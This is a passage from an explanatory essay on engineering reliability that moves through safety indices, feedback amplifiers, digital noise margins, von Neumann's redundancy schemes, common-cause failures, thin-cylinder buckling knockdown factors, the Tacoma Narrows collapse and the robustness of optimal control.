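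V² = V²(theory) + V²(material) + V²(dimensions)

Suppose the material varies by 10%, the dimensions by 5% and the ratio of tested to predicted strength by 6%. Together these make the strength vary by 12.7%. If the mean strength is 200 and the load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, β is 3.1 and about one structure in 1,000 fails. With a less accurate theory, for which the ratio of tested to predicted strength varies by 20%, the strength varies by 22.9%, β falls to 2 and about one structure in 44 fails. To bring β back to 3.1, the engineer has to raise the mean strength from 200 to about 370.

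An engineer can therefore use an inaccurate theory safely if someone has measured its error and the client will pay for the extra material. Designers of thin cylinders do this with knockdown factors taken from tests. But the measured scatter applies only to structures like those tested. If beams of a new shape fail in a way that none of the specimens did, the old ratios don't account for that failure, and engineers can't detect the problem from the formula for V.

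### Tails that nobody has measured

A yearly failure probability of one in 100,000 depends on extremely rare loads and unusually weak members. Engineers have plenty of measurements near the average but almost none at these extremes, so they extend a curve fitted to the measurements they have. The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for a load whose yearly maximum has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The second curve is the Gumbel distribution, which fits yearly wind extremes according to the National Bureau of Standards team.

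| Level | Chance of exceeding it in a year, normal curve | Chance of exceeding it in a year, Gumbel curve |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 16% | 14% |
| 140 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 160 | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| 184 | 0.0013% | 0.26% |

On the normal curve, a structure with a strength of exactly 184 has a β of 4.2 and would fail about once in 75,000 years, but on the Gumbel curve it would fail about once in 390 years. Fifty years of records would probably not show which curve is right, because they would contain about one value above 140 if loads follow the normal curve and about two if they follow the Gumbel curve. Engineers have a reason to use the Gumbel curve for wind, but not for many other loads, where the data near the average fit several curves equally well.

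The method of calculation can matter almost as much. The National Bureau of Standards report works through the example of a steel beam that fails if its yield stress, multiplied by a measure of its cross-section, is less than the bending load. Early reliability methods replaced the failure condition with a straight-line approximation around the average values. When the condition was written in terms of strength, this gave a β of 3.97, or a failure probability of about one in 28,000. When the same physical condition was written in terms of stress, it gave 4.28, or about one in 107,000. A better method, which approximates the condition near the most likely point of failure and allows for the lopsided distribution of yield stress, gave 5.14, or about one in 7 million.

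The report therefore calls such probabilities "notional" where the distributions are uncertain, and recommends them only for comparing designs. The JCSS targets are also limited to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures due to human error or ignorance. The β calculated for a design therefore does not change if a contractor leaves out half the bolts.

The numbers are supported mostly by the calibration. If committees set β to match buildings that have stood for decades, an error in the tails affects old and new designs in much the same way and largely cancels in the comparison, but only when the new designs resemble the old ones. Similarly, Ellingwood writes in the NIST history that setting safety factors by experience and judgement worked well while technology was stable or changed slowly and engineers had failures to learn from. He offers probability as a more systematic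 replacement. It lets engineers combine what they know about loads and materials that have never appeared together in one building, but it can't supply a record of performance for a new kind of structure.

### Feedback

A margin has to cover every error that might occur, because the builder fixes the strength in advance. A system that can measure its own output while it runs can correct errors as they occur.

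In the 1920s, telephone companies needed amplifiers for long-distance calls. Each amplifier distorted the signal a little, and a call passed through many in turn. If a hundred amplifiers in a row each give 1% less gain than intended, only 37% of the intended signal comes out. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, had worked on the problem for years. *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* recounts that he thought of a solution on the ferry to work on 2 August 1927 and wrote it down on a blank page of his newspaper.

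Black proposed building an amplifier with far more gain than necessary, and subtracting a fraction of its output from its input. Let the amplifier multiply its input by A, let the signal coming in be x and the output y, and let B be the fraction fed back. The amplifier then receives x − By, so

y = A(x − By)

Collecting the terms in y gives y(1 + AB) = Ax, and the gain of the whole circuit is

y/x = A/(1 + AB)

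When AB is much larger than 1, this is very nearly 1/B, and A hardly matters. With B = 0.01 and A = 100,000, the gain is 99.9. If ageing tubes halve A to 50,000, the gain falls only to 99.8. In general, a small percentage change in A changes the gain by that percentage divided by 1 + AB, which is 1,001 here. If A halved in each of a hundred such amplifiers connected in a row, the chain would deliver about 90% of its original output. In a passage reproduced in the University of Illinois' *The Benefits of Negative Feedback*, Black described his method as a way to "throw away the excess gain" in exchange for steady gain and low distortion.

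Feedback also corrects errors whose cause nobody has identified. Suppose something inside the amplifier adds an unwanted signal d to the output. Then y = A(x − By) + d, and solving for y shows that d appears in the output divided by 1 + AB. If 1 + AB is 1,000, feedback reduces d a thousandfold, and the designer doesn't need to know whether it came from a worn tube, a humming power supply or an effect that no textbook mentions. A safety margin can't do this, because the engineer must guess the size of the unknown effect in advance.

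However, the circuit corrects only errors it can measure. If B is 1% too large, the gain is 1% too small, and extra amplification doesn't help. If the feedback path adds a false reading, the circuit adjusts the output to match it. Black could accept this because B is set by simple passive parts, which are much steadier than vacuum tubes. Feedback moves the need for accuracy from the amplifier to the sensor, so it is worthwhile only where the sensor is easier to make accurate. Feedback also needs reserve power, because an amplifier already at its maximum output can't raise it further to correct an error.

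The correction must also arrive in time. Imagine a shower that is 10 degrees too cold, with a bather who adjusts the tap every ten seconds by the full amount of the error, but feels the temperature of ten seconds earlier. The successive errors are

10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, …

and the water swings between too cold and too hot forever. If she corrects only half the error each time, the sequence is 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25, and the swings die out. If she corrects one and a half times the error, they grow. The tap and the sensor work perfectly in all three cases.

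In an amplifier, if the signal takes half a cycle to travel round the feedback loop, a peak comes back as a trough. Subtracting it then reinforces the input, so the denominator of the gain formula changes from 1 + AB to 1 − AB. When AB equals 1 at that frequency, the circuit can produce an output with no input. A delay of one microsecond is half a cycle at 500,000 cycles per second, so in a simple design AB must fall below 1 before that frequency. The delay therefore limits how much feedback the engineer can use and how much correction it provides.

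Black knew about this danger, and his description of the invention includes the condition that he "kept the device from oscillating". According to *Introduction to stabilized feed-back amplifiers* (1999), he asked his colleague Harry Nyquist for help, and Nyquist developed a theory of when feedback is stable. Nyquist's test uses the response measured around the loop at each frequency, so an engineer can apply it without equations for the inside of the amplifier, but still needs to know that response, including its delay, over the whole range of conditions. Some feedback designs became unstable because the model differed slightly from the machine just where the correction was strongest.

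Feedback can correct an error only after it has occurred, which explains why civil engineers rely on margins instead. A telephone listener doesn't notice an amplifier error that lasts a microsecond, but a bridge that has begun to buckle may be beyond correction.

### Restoring a clean signal

Even with Black's amplifiers, small errors build up along a chain. Random noise grows with the square root of the number of stages, so if each of 10,000 stages adds 0.05 volts of noise, the total reaches 5 volts, which would be larger than most signals in electronic circuits.

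Digital circuits avoid this by using only two of the many values a signal could carry. In TTL, a once standard family of 5-volt logic chips, a voltage near zero stands for 0 and a higher one stands for 1. A chip must send a 0 as less than 0.4 volts, but the next chip must accept anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. The first chip must send a 1 as at least 2.4 volts, and the next must accept anything above 2.0. The 0.4-volt gap in each case is called the noise margin. If the noise is smaller than this, the next chip still reads the right value and sends out a new voltage within the stricter limits, so errors do not build up along the chain.

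The noise margin works like β. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 volts, it has to exceed eight standard deviations to cause an error. The chance of an error in the 10,000 stages is then about one in 160 billion. If the noise doubles to 0.1 volts, the margin is only four standard deviations, and the chance rises to about one in four. Digital systems can therefore go from near-perfect to useless over a small range of conditions, with little warning. These figures also assume the noise stays normally distributed far into the tail, and a nearby motor switching on may produce a spike that this distribution doesn't predict.

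Restoration lets programmers treat a chip as a device for manipulating zeros and ones and ignore its exact voltages, which almost never affect the answer. But a 0 that has turned into a 1 looks exactly like a correct 1, so every later stage will restore it as a 1. Systems that must catch such errors need extra information, such as TCP's checksums, or another copy of the calculation.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

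Early computers used vacuum tubes that failed often. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann investigated whether a machine could be more dependable than its parts. He first showed how errors accumulate when nothing controls them. If a one-bit memory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping by mistake in each cycle, its chance of holding the right value after a thousand cycles is only 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

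His first remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability q, and the copies fail independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong or when all three are:

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

With q = 0.01, this is about 0.0003, so voting makes errors some thirty times rarer. But the voter is a component too. If it gives the wrong output with probability e, the probability of error after the vote is

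e + (1 − 2e)(3q² − 2q³)

The output can never be more reliable than the last voter. If each voter's error rate e is 8%, repeated voting settles at an output error of about 10%. Each round increases the error when e is above one in six, until the output is no better than chance.

Tripling the machine at every step also takes far too many components. Von Neumann calculated that a chain of 160 operations would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them, which he compared with the number of electrons in the universe. He therefore proposed a second scheme, in which a bundle of N wires carries each signal. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the signal is read as yes, and if at most 7% are on, it is read as no. After each operation, a restoring stage combines the wires at random in threes and takes the majority of each group. If 20% of the wires are wrong and the components work perfectly, one round of restoration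 reduces the proportion of wrong wires to 10.4%, a second to 3.0% and a third to 0.3%. This is the same idea as the noise margin, with a proportion of wires in place of a voltage.

Real restoring components make mistakes as well, and in this scheme the method works only if each errs less than about 1.07% of the time. Below that limit, the designer can make the whole as reliable as she likes by adding wires. For components that fail once in 200 operations, the 2010 edition of the lectures gives these recalculated probabilities:

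| Wires in each bundle | Probability that an operation fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 9 in 10 billion billion |

Von Neumann found that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles a quarter larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable. He considered the scheme impractical with the technology of his day, and the electronics industry mostly made far better components instead. His result still established that a reliable system does not require perfect parts. It does require continual repair, because stored information decays and "must be actively maintained", as Gács (1986) puts it in a later paper on the same problem.

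### Shared causes of failure

All of these results depend on failures being independent. Von Neumann's scheme has to shuffle the wires, because it fails when errors arrive together at the same voter. He also assumed that every component always fails with the same fixed probability, which he called "unrealistic" because the probability may change with time, the inputs and the environment. For example, a hot day can make every tube in a building less reliable at once.

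The table compares a group of fully independent pumps with a group in which 1% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables every pump in the group, rather than the 10% assumed earlier. As in the earlier example, each pump fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with 1% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | 11 in a million |
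| 3 | 1 in a billion | 10 in a million |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 10 in a million |

A third and fourth pump add almost nothing to reliability, because some failures disable all the pumps at once. If the pumps failed independently, four would be a million times more reliable than two. Making each pump ten times more reliable would help more than adding another hundred, provided that these shared failures also became ten times rarer.

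This is the beta-factor model, the simplest in common use (its beta is a fraction of failures, not the reliability index). PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that it assumes a shared cause always disables the whole group. A real shared cause may disable only two pumps out of four, so American nuclear engineers mostly use models based on how many components each event disabled.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimates from the operating records of American nuclear plants. For pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.07% of failure-to-start events disable both pumps. Suppose again that each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. In about 505,000 demands on a pair, there would be roughly 1,000 failure events, 11 of which would leave the plant with no working pump. That is one in 47,000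 demands, about 21 times as often as if the pumps failed independently.

An estimated 3.5% of pump failures caused by heat, vibration, debris or other environmental factors disable both pumps, more than three times the share for pump failures overall. Engineers can reduce this share by putting the pumps in separate rooms, giving them separate power supplies or buying them from different manufacturers, but the second pump then costs more to buy and maintain. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems.

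The frequency of common-cause events is getting harder to measure, partly because they have become rarer. Ma and colleagues count about 33 a year between 1997 and 2001, but about three a year between 2017 and 2020. They warn that estimates will become more difficult as the data run out, and that engineers may need a new method. The remaining uncertainty is large compared with the numbers in the table, where raising the shared fraction from 1% to 2% doubles the risk and adding a fourth pump makes no visible difference.

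Software is an extreme case. Copies of a program are identical, unlike copies of a pump, which differ slightly in wear and manufacture and so rarely break in the same minute. An error in the code therefore gives the same wrong answer on every computer that receives the same data. A majority vote among the computers protects against a damaged chip in one of them, but not against a programming error. Ma and colleagues list redundant software that performs the same function among the possible sources of common-cause failure in digital control systems, and in 2024 the regulator commissioned a study of whether operating records could provide failure rates for it.

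## Thin cylinders under load: a theory corrected by tests

Rocket tanks, grain silos and drink cans are thin-walled cylinders that carry weight from above. Early in the twentieth century, theorists worked out how much load a perfect cylinder can take before it collapses, but some real cylinders collapsed at a tenth of that load. Engineers kept the theory, multiplied the predicted load by a knockdown factor taken from tests, and used the result in designing the Space Shuttle's fuel tank and booster rockets.

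These cylinders collapse by buckling. If you press down on an upright plastic ruler, it stays straight at first, then suddenly bows sideways. The plastic hasn't broken, but the straight shape is no longer stable. When a thin cylinder buckles, it snaps into a pattern of dents and loses much of its strength at once, whereas a flat sheet held at its edges bulges gradually and can go on carrying load.

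### The perfect cylinder

The standard theory treats the wall as a perfect cylinder of even thickness under a perfectly even load. Let r be the radius, t the wall thickness and E the stiffness of the material (Young's modulus). Suppose the wall starts to ripple in rings, like a bellows. The wall resists bending, and it resists short ripples more than long ones. Each ring of the wall also resists being stretched or squeezed around its circumference, and this matters more for long ripples. If p is 2π divided by the length of a ripple, the load per unit of circumference that will just hold the ripple in place is

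N = Dp² + Et/(r²p²)

Here D = Et³/12(1 − ν²) is the wall's resistance to bending, and ν (Poisson's ratio) measures how much the material bulges sideways when squeezed. The wall buckles at the ripple length that needs the least load, which is where the two terms are equal. That gives N = 2√(D × Et/r²), and dividing by the thickness gives the classical buckling stress:

σ = E/√(3(1 − ν²)) × t/r

For common metals ν is about 0.3, so σ is about 0.605 × E × t/r.

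An aluminium cylinder with a radius of one metre and a wall one millimetre thick has an r/t of 1,000. Aluminium has a stiffness of about 70,000 newtons per square millimetre, so the buckling stress is about 42 newtons per square millimetre, far below the stress at which a strong aluminium alloy would start to deform permanently. Multiplying the buckling stress by the cross-sectional area of the wall gives a buckling load of 266,000 newtons, or the weight of about 27 tonnes.

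### What the tests found

Aircraft designers began to use thin load-bearing shells in the late 1920s, and laboratories started crushing cylinders to check the theory. Some buckled at only 10% of the predicted load, according to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), the latest revision of the design guide SP-8007. Results varied widely even when the same researcher tested nominally identical cylinders. From the mid-1930s to the late 1950s, most experimenters were trying to supply designers with numbers rather than find out why the predictions were wrong.

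The theory makes several false assumptions, but none of the effects considered here explains a 90% loss in buckling load. For example, the theory assumes that the wall can expand freely as the load squeezes it, whereas real supports hold the ends in. In plain cylinders, this restraint can lower the buckling load by 10–20%. Certain end supports would halve the load, but they require an edge that is free to slide around the circumference, which real structures don't have. In one set of calculations, slightly uneven loading by itself lowered the buckling load by 3–5%.

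The main cause was the assumption that the cylinder is perfectly round. In 1941 Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-Shen Tsien showed that a perfect cylinder can also rest in buckled shapes at loads well below the classical one. Such shapes exist because a thin wall, like a tube of paper, can crease into flat diamond-shaped facets with almost no stretching. A wall folded this way no longer gets much support from its rings.

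An undented cylinder under load is therefore a little like a ball in a hollow near the edge of a cliff. The rim of the hollow gets lower as the load increases and disappears at the classical load. Below that load, the ball stays put unless something pushes it over the rim.

Abramian, Virot and colleagues (2020), in *Nondestructive Prediction of the Buckling Load of Imperfect Shells*, measured the height of this rim on small drink cans. They compressed a can from above and slowly pressed a steel marble into its side. With 592 newtons on top, about the weight of a person, the can's resistance to the marble peaked at 0.75 newtons, about the weight of an egg and a half. By then the marble had moved 0.44 millimetres, and pushing it further would eventually have collapsed the can. The peak force shrank as the load on top increased.

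A dent left by manufacturing has much the same effect as the marble, because it starts the wall part of the way towards a buckled shape. In 1950 Lloyd Donnell and C. C. Wan added such imperfections to the calculation. As their imperfect cylinder shortened under load, its resistance rose to a peak below the classical value and then fell. Larger imperfections lowered the peak, and when they were large enough the cylinder gave way gradually instead of snapping.

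### Koiter's relation

The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how much strength a dent costs, in a thesis of 1945 that was little read in English for years. His model has shallow ring-shaped ripples along the whole cylinder, with the same spacing as the ripples in the classical theory. Let ε be their depth divided by the wall thickness, and γ the fraction of the classical load that the cylinder can still carry. Then

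γ = 1 + αε − √(αε(2 + αε)), with α = ¾√(3(1 − ν²))

For common metals, α is about 1.24. Ripples 1% as deep as the wall is thick reduce the cylinder's strength by 15%, and ripples 10% as deep reduce it by 39%. On the aluminium cylinder, which is two metres across, the larger ripples would be a tenth of a millimetre deep.

When ε is small, the formula gives a lost fraction close to √(2αε). Because of the square root, halving the ripples on a cylinder reduces the loss by only about 30%, whereas halving a pendulum's small swing makes the error in its formula four times smaller. The first condition for using a false model safely, that small errors in the assumptions produce only small errors in the answer, fails badly here. The square root also accounts for much of the scatter, since two cylinders that look identical can easily differ by a tenth of a wall thickness.

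The formula is an approximation for shallow ripples. At a depth of one wall thickness, it gives a remaining strength of 24%, while Budiansky and Hutchinson report in *Buckling of circular cylindrical shells under axial compression* that a fuller calculation by Koiter gave about 20%. Real dents are rarely neat rings with the most damaging spacing, so a dent of a given depth may do less harm than the formula predicts.

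Knowing the cause didn't immediately help designers, because they would have needed to know the shape of every dent in a cylinder that nobody had built yet. There were also not yet computers that could handle the resulting equations.

### A curve under the test results

NASA's answer, published in 1965 and revised in 1968, was to collect the test results and draw a curve beneath most of them. The evidence for plain cylinders included about 200 compression tests made between 1928 and 1960. The specimens were made of aluminium, steel, Mylar (a plastic film) and duralumin, with r/t from about 80 to 4,150 and lengths from half the radius to five times the radius. For r/t below 1,500, the recommended knockdown factor is

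γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = (1/16)√(r/t)

For the aluminium cylinder, √1,000 is 31.6 and φ is 1.98. The term e^(−φ) is then 0.139, and

γ = 1 − 0.901 × 0.861 = 0.224

The design stress falls from 42 to 9.5 newtons per square millimetre, and the load from 27 tonnes to about 6. Both must still be reduced by the ordinary safety factor. To carry the original 27 tonnes under this rule, the wall would have to be 1.8 millimetres thick, making the cylinder 80% heavier than the theory for a perfect cylinder suggests.

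The theory lets engineers apply test results from one cylinder to another. It treats buckling stress as proportional to stiffness and compares cylinders by the ratio of radius to thickness. Engineers can therefore put a Mylar cylinder and a steel one on the same chart, although steel is dozens of times stiffer, and use both as evidence about an aluminium tank. With only a list of about 200 collapse loads, they would have had no good way to apply the results to the next design. The tests are still needed to set a safe load, because engineers relying on the theory alone might have put 27 tonnes on a cylinder that could fail at 6.

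The tests also corrected part of how the theory scales with r/t. According to the classical formula, a cylinder with an r/t of 1,000 should buckle at a tenth of the stress of one with an r/t of 100. With NASA's factors, its design stress is about 1/26 of the other cylinder's. Budiansky and Hutchinson point out that calculations for imperfect cylinders don't produce this extra drop if the dents stay the same size relative to the wall thickness. They suggest that thinner walls probably have dents that are larger in proportion to their thickness.

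A rough check supports them. For cylinders with a radius of one metre, the last column of the table shows the ripples that, by Koiter's formula, would cause the same loss as NASA's factor.

| r/t | Wall thickness | NASA's knockdown factor | Ripple depth giving the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 mm | 0.58 | 1.2 mm |
| 250 | 4 mm | 0.43 | 1.2 mm |
| 500 | 2 mm | 0.32 | 1.2 mm |
| 1,000 | 1 mm | 0.22 | 1.1 mm |

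The ripple depth hardly changes, so NASA's curve is close to what Koiter's theory predicts for cylinders that are all uneven by about a thousandth of their radius. Such ripples could plausibly explain the trend in the tests, but this does not establish that the old specimens had them. Researchers only began to survey the shapes of test cylinders systematically in the late 1960s, and the formula is least accurate for the deepest ripples in the table.

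Budiansky and Hutchinson also asked whether a lower bound like NASA's has any physical basis, or would keep falling as people tested more cylinders. Earlier theorists had hoped the floor would be the lowest load at which a perfect cylinder can rest in a buckled shape, but better calculations put that load well below the accepted factors, and perhaps at zero for very thin walls. In Budiansky and Hutchinson's model, a cylinder uneven enough to start buckling at less than about 30% of the classical load does so mildly, and can often carry more load afterwards. This gives some support to the factors of a quarter to a third that designers often used, though Budiansky and Hutchinson say that lower collapse loads are clearly possible.

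Designers can also make a cylinder less sensitive to imperfections by pressurising it, which pushes the wall outwards. The pressure also pushes the ends apart, which offsets some of the load. In the aluminium cylinder, half an atmosphere of pressure exerts about 157,000 newtons on the ends. That force alone raises the design load from 60,000 newtons to about 217,000. The benefit lasts only as long as the pressure does, so the designer must also check the loads on the tank when it is empty and unpressurised.

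### Putting the dents into the calculation

The 2020 revision of SP-8007 keeps the old method, which NASA calls the empirical approach, and describes two others. The methods differ mainly in where test results enter the calculation.

| Approach | What comes from measurement | When NASA recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | The fraction of theoretical strength that past cylinders kept | Early design, or when buckling doesn't determine the weight |
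| Semi-empirical | The same factor, converted into an assumed dent | Cylinders less sensitive to dents, such as stiffened ones |
| Analysis-based | The shape of the actual cylinder, or of others made the same way, plus tests of the model | When buckling determines the weight and validated models exist |

Bo Almroth and two colleagues proposed the semi-empirical approach in 1970. Ribs make a cylinder stiffer and usually less sensitive to dents, so the knockdown factor for a plain cylinder is too low for a ribbed one, but there are far too many possible rib arrangements to test them all. Instead, a designer finds the plain cylinder with an equivalent ratio of radius to thickness and looks up its knockdown factor. She then uses Koiter's formula in reverse to find how deep a dent would produce that factor. For a factor of 0.224, the dent is about 1.1 wall thicknesses deep. Finally, she assumes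 that the ribbed cylinder has the same dent and calculates its strength.

She also calculates the strength in a second way, treating the wall as a very wide column, and uses the higher of the two answers because both should be on the safe side. The method assumes that dents explain the gap between theory and tests, and that the ribbed cylinder is no more uneven than the plain ones were. Those assumptions are easier to defend than assuming that ribs make no difference. Engineers used the method alongside the older one for the Space Shuttle's external tank.

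In the analysis-based approach, engineers build a detailed computer model that includes the measured imperfections. Hilburger's *High-Fidelity Buckling Analysis of Composite Cylinders using the STAGS Finite Element Code* describes how NASA did this for three carbon-fibre cylinders, each about 40 centimetres across with a wall about a millimetre thick. Researchers measured the inner and outer surfaces of each cylinder every three millimetres along its length and every degree around it. On one cylinder, the wall was out of place by up to 1.5 times its thickness, and its thickness varied from 93% to 132% of the average. They also found narrow gaps between the strips of carbon-fibre tape, some too small for the measuring grid to record reliably. The model included all of this, along with the slightly uneven ends and the flexibility of the supports.

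NASA reports that such models routinely predict loads and displacements to within 5% of measurement. That accuracy depends on knowing the cylinder's real shape. NASA recommends that a model match validation tests to within 10% and reproduce where and how the buckling starts, since a model could predict the right load for the wrong reason.

A designer still needs to estimate a cylinder's dents before it is built, and can often do so because a manufacturing process tends to leave the same kind of unevenness each time. NASA describes a rocket tank section more than eight metres across, made by welding eight curved panels together. At each weld, the wall is pulled inwards by about 23 millimetres, ten times the thickness of its skin. Engineers can assume a similar pattern in the next tank made this way, and replace it with measurements once the tank has been built. Without such a record, they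 have to try many possible shapes and depths of dent, and they learn more about the design's sensitivity to dents than about its eventual strength.

### Old factors and new shells

In 2007 NASA started the Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor project to develop less cautious factors for modern rockets. In high-precision tests, cylinders commonly buckle at 70–90% of the classical load, while the old curve often allows less than half of it. If the aluminium cylinder could be designed with a factor of 0.7, it would carry 27 tonnes with a wall 1.2 millimetres thick instead of 1.8, saving a third of the metal.

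One reason for the gap is that many of the old specimens were made before researchers recognised, around 1950, how much dents mattered. Because the curve is a lower bound, only the weakest specimens determine it, and more good results wouldn't raise it. A badly made cylinder tested in the 1930s can therefore add weight to a rocket today. The curve also has no associated failure probability, unlike the reliability index for buildings.

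Hilburger, in *Developing the Next Generation Shell Buckling Design Factors and Technologies*, found similar problems in the factors for cylinders with ribs. SP-8007 recommended 0.75, but another NASA report from the same period recommended 0.65. The two reports shared an author but used different sets of tests, and he could not tell why they disagreed. Designers mostly chose the lower figure. Hilburger traced the tests behind both numbers and concluded that two of the test reports, which contain some of the lowest results in the collection, should not be used. In one, the skin between the ribs buckled early in some tests, although the designers had calculated a 40% margin against this. A former engineer at the company told him that staff had argued about whether to publish the data. In the other, two cylinders failed at loads about 20% lower than very similar ones, and the report gave no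 information that could explain the difference.

However, an overly cautious factor may also cover effects that nobody has calculated. Hilburger's project identified this risk at the start. Local buckling of the skin, flexible supports and heating in flight can all weaken a shell, and removing the excess caution may leave no allowance for them. The project therefore studied these effects separately and tested its new factors on both small and full-size cylinders. Engineers can also make the opposite mistake and count a weakness twice, by adding the effect of a weld to their computer model while keeping the old factor, which already allowed for such details.

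The old factors have the weakest support where designers have extended them to new kinds of cylinder. SP-8007's rule for unstiffened layered cylinders, which include many composite ones, slightly modifies the rule for plain metal. It is based on twelve specimens, three made of aluminium and reinforced plastic and nine of glass fibre and epoxy. The rule for sandwich walls, which have a light core between two thin skins, is based on two theoretical studies. Nobody has checked the main curve against experiments on cylinders longer than five times their radius.

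Even a cylinder with the right proportions may differ from those used to derive the curve. Abramian and colleagues tested aluminium drink cans with an r/t of about 274 and a height less than four times the radius, which puts them within the range of NASA's tests. With a typical stiffness for aluminium, the classical theory gives a buckling load of about 2,900 newtons, and NASA's factor of 0.42 reduces it to about 1,200. The cans buckled at between 761 and 1,108 newtons. On this calculation, NASA's rule overestimated their strength, although Abramian and colleagues say that it severely underestimates strength on average. They had drilled a one-millimetre hole in each can, but they believe this did not weaken it. A more likely reason for the low buckling loads is that a mass-produced can, with its shaped ends, differs from a laboratory cylinder.

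Their experiment also suggests a way to measure a shell's strength without knowing its dents. They pressed the marble in next to the hole, recorded the peak force, and repeated this with a little more load on top each time. They stopped before the can buckled and extrapolated to the load at which the peak force would reach zero. For one can, this predicted buckling at 893 newtons, and the can buckled at 887. Across the 38 cans, the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 6.9%, or 2.7% when buckling began near the hole. The method stopped working more than about a centimetre from the hole. The hole was there to make the cans start buckling at a known place. On a shell without one, engineers would probably have to probe many places to find the weakest.

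## Designs whose guarantees did not hold

Tests showed designers of thin cylinders that their theory overestimated the load a cylinder could carry. A model is harder to guard against when its guarantee rests on a false assumption but looks sound, perhaps because somebody has proved it. Guarantees of this kind did not hold for a suspension bridge, two kinds of automatic control, and software with machine-checked proofs.

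### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fell on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. Its main span was 853 metres long, but the deck was only 12 metres wide and 2.4 metres deep. The designer, Leon Moisseiff, justified this slenderness with deflection theory, which allows for the way a suspension bridge changes shape under load. In a long span, the heavy cables largely hold the deck in place, so the deck needs less stiffness than cruder theories imply.

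This was a good theory of steady loads, but it left out how a moving deck changes the wind's forces on it. The bridge could easily resist a steady wind. The wind that morning blew at 18 metres a second, which gives a pressure of about 200 newtons per square metre, or roughly 500 newtons on each metre of the deck. This is about 1% of the deck's weight.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, describe what happened. Early in the morning the deck was rising and falling about 0.6 times a second. Around ten o'clock it abruptly began to twist about its centre line, eventually by up to 45 degrees, and an hour later it broke. According to Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, an engineering professor with a stopwatch timed the last twists at five seconds each. (Video copies of the famous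 film show them 50% too fast.)

Resonance does not explain the twisting that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, although many textbooks say it does. Wind passing a blunt object sheds vortices in a regular rhythm, and vibrations build up if that rhythm matches one of the object's natural frequencies. But the wind would have shed vortices from the bridge's deck about once a second, five times too fast to match the twisting. Resonance also peaks at a particular wind speed, whereas the twisting force grew steadily with the wind. Olson and colleagues trace the resonance explanation to a newspaper article published two days after the collapse.

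The engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan set out a better explanation in 1991. Let θ be the angle of twist, b the damping from friction in the structure, and a the contribution of the wind, which depends on its speed. A simple version of the equation, in notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is

d²θ/dt² + (b − a) dθ/dt + ω²θ = 0

The right side is zero because no outside force pushes in rhythm. The size of the twist changes as e^((a − b)t/2), so it dies away if a is less than b and grows if a is greater. If the net damping is minus 1% of the amount that would prevent oscillation, each five-second twist is 6.5% larger than the last, and the motion doubles in less than a minute. *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, by the physicists Daniel Green and William Unruh, compares this with blowing across a beer bottle, where a steady airflow produces a note.

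Song and colleagues simulated the bridge from rest in a steady wind. The deck first vibrated vertically, because the vortices synchronised with its motion, and then developed a twisting motion that grew exponentially. Both motions had frequencies close to those recorded in 1940. Resonance with vortices therefore explains the vertical motion but not the twisting that destroyed the bridge. In the simulation, the critical wind speed was just under four times the product of the twisting frequency and the deck's width. With one twisting cycle every five seconds, that is a little under 10 metres a second, about half the wind speed on the day of the collapse.

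Their simulation is also an idealisation. To make it manageable, they gave the air about 300 times its real viscosity, arguing that this matters little because the deck's sharp edges fix where the flow separates. Other researchers have modelled the structure without air and produced sudden twisting by starting with a large vertical motion. Those models may explain part of the transition, but not what set the bridge moving.

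Engineers now build bridges with stiffer decks and devices that damp oscillations, and sometimes leave a slot along the middle of the deck to even out the pressure. *Modern approaches to solution of the wind problems of long span bridges* notes that historians have identified many related cases from before the Tacoma Narrows collapse. Still, designers long remained less familiar with wind-induced oscillations than with static problems.

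### Optimal control

Around 1960, engineers began using computers to calculate the best controller for a given model. The linear-quadratic regulator assumes a linear system and minimises the sum of the squares of the deviations and of the control effort. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström list its use in aircraft and the space programme, where good models were often available.

The simplest case has one variable. Let x be the deviation, u the correction, and a a positive number, so that the deviation grows if nobody corrects it:

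dx/dt = ax + u

The designer chooses a weight q for deviations and minimises the total of qx² + u² over time. The best correction is u = −kx, where k satisfies k² − 2ak − q = 0, and so

k = a + √(a² + q)

If the actuator, the motor or valve that applies the correction, delivers m times the intended push, then dx/dt = (a − mk)x, and the deviation dies away when mk is greater than a. Since k is always greater than 2a, this holds for any m of one half or more, so the regulator stays stable even if the actuator is half as strong as the model assumes, or any number of times stronger.

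Theorists proved that the same guarantee holds for regulators with many variables, and that the correction can lag by up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle, without making the system unstable. Each guarantee covers only one error at a time. With a = 1 and q = 3, k is 3 and the system tolerates a delay of 0.43 seconds. If the actuator is also ten times too strong, a delay of just over 0.05 seconds makes the system unstable.

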